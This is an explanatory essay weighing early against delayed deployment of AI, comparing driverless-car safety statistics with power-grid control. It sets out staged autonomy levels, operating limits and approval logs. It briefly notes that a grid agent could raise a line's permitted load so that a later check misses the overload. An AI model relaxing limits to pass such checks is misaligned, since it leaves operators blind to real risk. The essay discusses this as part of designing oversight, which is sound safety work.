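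### What waiting can cost

People also die while developers collect proof that an AI is safe. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, and the RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled how delaying the introduction of driverless cars would affect the number of road deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios.

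In one scenario, self-driving cars that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90 percent safer by 2035, cover 80 percent of all miles by 2060, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are 90 percent safer. The cars then spread faster, taking 30 years to reach 80 percent of miles, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070. In all 500 scenarios, early introduction saved more lives in the long run.

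The number of lives saved each year is roughly

lives saved = deaths without the cars × share of miles they drive × reduction in the death rate

A simplified calculation shows which assumptions matter most. It holds deaths without the cars at 37,000 a year and increases the cars' share of miles by the same amount each year.

| When the cars arrive and how safe they are | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
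| 2020, 10% safer, improving to 90% by 2035 | 780,000 |
| 2020, 10% safer until 2040, then 90% | 680,000 |
| 2020, 10% more dangerous until 2040, then 90% safer | 650,000 |
| 2040, 90% safer | 400,000 |
| 2020, but a backlash stops their use until 2050, then 90% safer | 180,000 |
| 2020, 10% safer, never improving | 90,000 |

In this calculation, as in RAND's figures, introducing self-driving cars early saves nearly twice as many lives as waiting, but only about 7 percent of the benefit comes before 2035. Early cars would still save 280,000 more lives even if they improved no sooner than delayed ones, because they would already have replaced many human drivers by 2040. The argument for early introduction therefore depends far more on whether the cars eventually become very safe, and whether the public tolerates them until then, than on the faster improvement from road use, which RAND stresses.

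The same arithmetic also favours cars that are more dangerous than people. They would kill about 15,000 extra people by 2040 and still come out ahead of waiting by 2070. Anyone who finds that unacceptable already thinks that more than the total number of deaths matters. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, themselves raise the question of how to trade smaller short-term risks against larger long-term gains. Kalra also told RAND that a backlash against one crash could cause the greatest loss of life, and that the right time to introduce the cars was "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her spouse co-founded Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the work.)

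There was also no accepted way to tell whether a self-driving car was safer than a human driver. Showing that a fleet's death rate was 10 percent below the human rate would take about 22 billion miles of driving, more than a century at Waymo's pace in March 2026. If the cars were 90 percent safer, a few hundred million miles might be enough to show they were safer than people. Requiring proof therefore delays slight improvements much more than large ones.

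Dalrymple argues that AI could detect early signs of transformer failure in power grids, respond to problems in milliseconds and let operators run with smaller safety margins. When he wrote, Britain's National Grid was spending over £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand. But he wants mathematical guarantees before anyone uses AI this way, so he argues for developing them quickly.

Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory makes a more direct case for speed in POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. He says billions of situations could plausibly arise on the US grid, that operators examine only a few, and that his teams' models can do some studies up to a thousand times faster. However, delays lead to lost lives or money only if the AI works, and many projects disappoint. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) cites data from across industries in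 which 95 percent of organisations reported little or no measurable return on AI.

### Who is behind the average?

Koopman and Widen consider lower average risk necessary but not sufficient. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that automated cars reduce annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but that every victim is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He expects the public to reject that outcome despite the 30,000 lives saved.

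Koopman's example is deliberately extreme, and Waymo's figures show fewer injuries in every listed type of crash, including those with pedestrians. What the public would accept is also a different question from what is right. But the example's stronger point is that if all the deaths had one cause, the company could fix it or keep the cars away from schools, so society would not have to choose between faulty cars and human drivers.

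Comparing a car with the average can also make self-driving software look responsible for safety gains that came from another feature. Suppose automatic emergency braking reduces crashes from 100 to 70 over a certain distance, and self-driving software then raises them by 11 percent, to about 78. The maker could advertise 22 percent fewer crashes than the average car, although the car would be safer with the software off. The 11 percent comes from a study cited by Koopman and Widen that estimated how one automation feature affected early users' crash rates.

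Koopman proposes several requirements for a car. It should be at least as safe on average as comparable human-driven cars, add no substantial risk for any identifiable group, follow the rules of the road and have no unresolved defect that would justify a recall. A very good result on one requirement could not make up for failing another. Once a car met them all, he would not delay its use to improve it further. He and Kalra both reject waiting for perfection, and disagree mainly about how much average safety can justify.

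His approach makes testing harder. If a regulator checked 20 groups of road users, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a car that was no more dangerous to any of them would still have a 64 percent chance of failing at least one check. Regulators would have to decide in advance which groups to check and how large an increase in danger counts as substantial. Checking small groups might require more miles than any fleet has driven.

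### Does the argument from roads apply to grids?

Human drivers kill people every day, mostly in separate crashes, so even a modest improvement saves lives soon. Large grids rarely fail as a whole, so AI has fewer failures to prevent there. A single mistake could affect millions of people. Grid operators also keep within explicit limits, such as the N-1 rule, rather than "optimize 'on average,'" as Dai and colleagues put it.

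Rare failures also make a bad system harder to recognise. Suppose a new system would either halve the rate of serious failures or quadruple it, and five years of study would reveal which. Let *b* be the number of serious failures per year without it. If the system is good, using it immediately prevents 2.5*b* failures over the five years. If it is bad, the damage depends on how soon operators notice.

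| | Fleet of cars | National grid |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice a bad system (assumed) | 1 month | 5 years |
| Extra failures from a bad system | 0.25*b* | 15*b* |
| Chance that the system is good needed to break even | 9% | 86% |

A grid that normally has one major blackout in 20 years would have one every five years on average with the bad system, but would still have a 37 percent chance of having none in five years. The calculation leaves out consent and who gets hurt, so it would not justify putting a car on the road with only a 9 percent chance of being good. But it shows why early use is much harder to defend where operators learn slowly.

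The argument from roads works better for small, frequent grid problems. Fallen branches and broken transformers cut power to individual streets often enough for a utility to learn fairly soon whether an AI that schedules repairs is helping. Waiting may also do more harm than the grid's past record suggests. Zhang and colleagues note that variable renewable generation forces operators to revise their plans more often, while the number of licensed dispatchers cannot grow as fast.

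### Advice first, then limited action

Staged use lets operators learn sooner and with less at stake. The AI first gives advice, then takes small actions, and later takes larger ones. Developers still need evidence before each stage, but at first they have to support a much smaller claim.

GridOptions, one of the first AI advice tools in a grid control room, offers operators several plans for relieving congested lines. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) recommends introducing such tools gradually so that staff can learn how far to trust them. Operators can check every plan against the N-1 rule, including the plans they reject, so they would find out within weeks, and without a blackout, if the tool often gave bad advice.

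Zhang and colleagues propose five levels of independence for grid agents and state what evidence each requires.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read information | Complete records of its sources, which staff can replay |
| A2 | Advise | Staff can explain why they accepted or rejected its advice |
| A3 | Decide which problem to solve, but not carry out the solution | In rare conditions, its choice of which limits to relax reflects their physical importance |
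| A4 | Act within set limits | Every step stays within the limits, and it never promises the same resource twice |
| A5 | Act more widely under supervision | Staff have taken over successfully in drills covering rare conditions |

The evidence for A3 matters because sometimes no solution satisfies every limit. If an agent raised a line's permitted load to find a solution, a later check might use the raised figure and find nothing wrong. The evidence for A4 covers every step because a series of switching operations can overload a line before reaching a safe state.

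Zhang and colleagues would not let an agent advance just because it had run for many hours, since those hours might include no emergencies. By the rule of three, an agent must handle 300 severe storms without a failure to show that it mishandles fewer than one in 100. A grid with five such storms a year would need 60 years, so most of the evidence would have to come from recorded or simulated emergencies. Zhang and colleagues would also repeat the assessment whenever the agent's memory or tools changed, and regularly withdraw the agent to test whether staff could still take over in time.

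Before an AI starts acting, engineers can set limits that make even its worst choice tolerable. If a grid has 1,000 MW in reserve, an AI that can change output by only 50 MW cannot use up that reserve. Twenty copies making the same mistake could, so the limit must cover their combined changes. Tapia and colleagues warn that early successes may hide problems that appear only when many companies use AI. An increase in the number of users should therefore count as a new stage. RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electric system, and these reports would let regulators see such an increase coming.

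Robotaxi companies can stage their updates too. If only 1 percent of the fleet received the faulty update described earlier, it would cause a crash about once every 18 days. There would probably be no further crash during the two days the company needed to reverse the update, compared with 11 if every car had it.

An agent can be useful even if it does only some of the tasks in running a grid. Agents in California already review maintenance requests without any power to act on them. Zhang and colleagues object to such partial use. An agent that stops at a plan, for instance, leaves staff to work out a safe order for the switching. But this shows only that partial use is less valuable. Zhang and colleagues also have no results from real grids, and their own levels let people approve an agent's work.

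Many utilities may not be ready for even the lowest level. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. In August, EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electric power industry, announced a project to develop levels of autonomy, templates for evidence and a tool for assessing risk.

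Better records are technically possible. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a prototype control-room assistant that needs a person's approval before it uses any tool that changes something. Each approval works once, for one user and one exact command. The software logs each approval, so investigators can later see who approved what.
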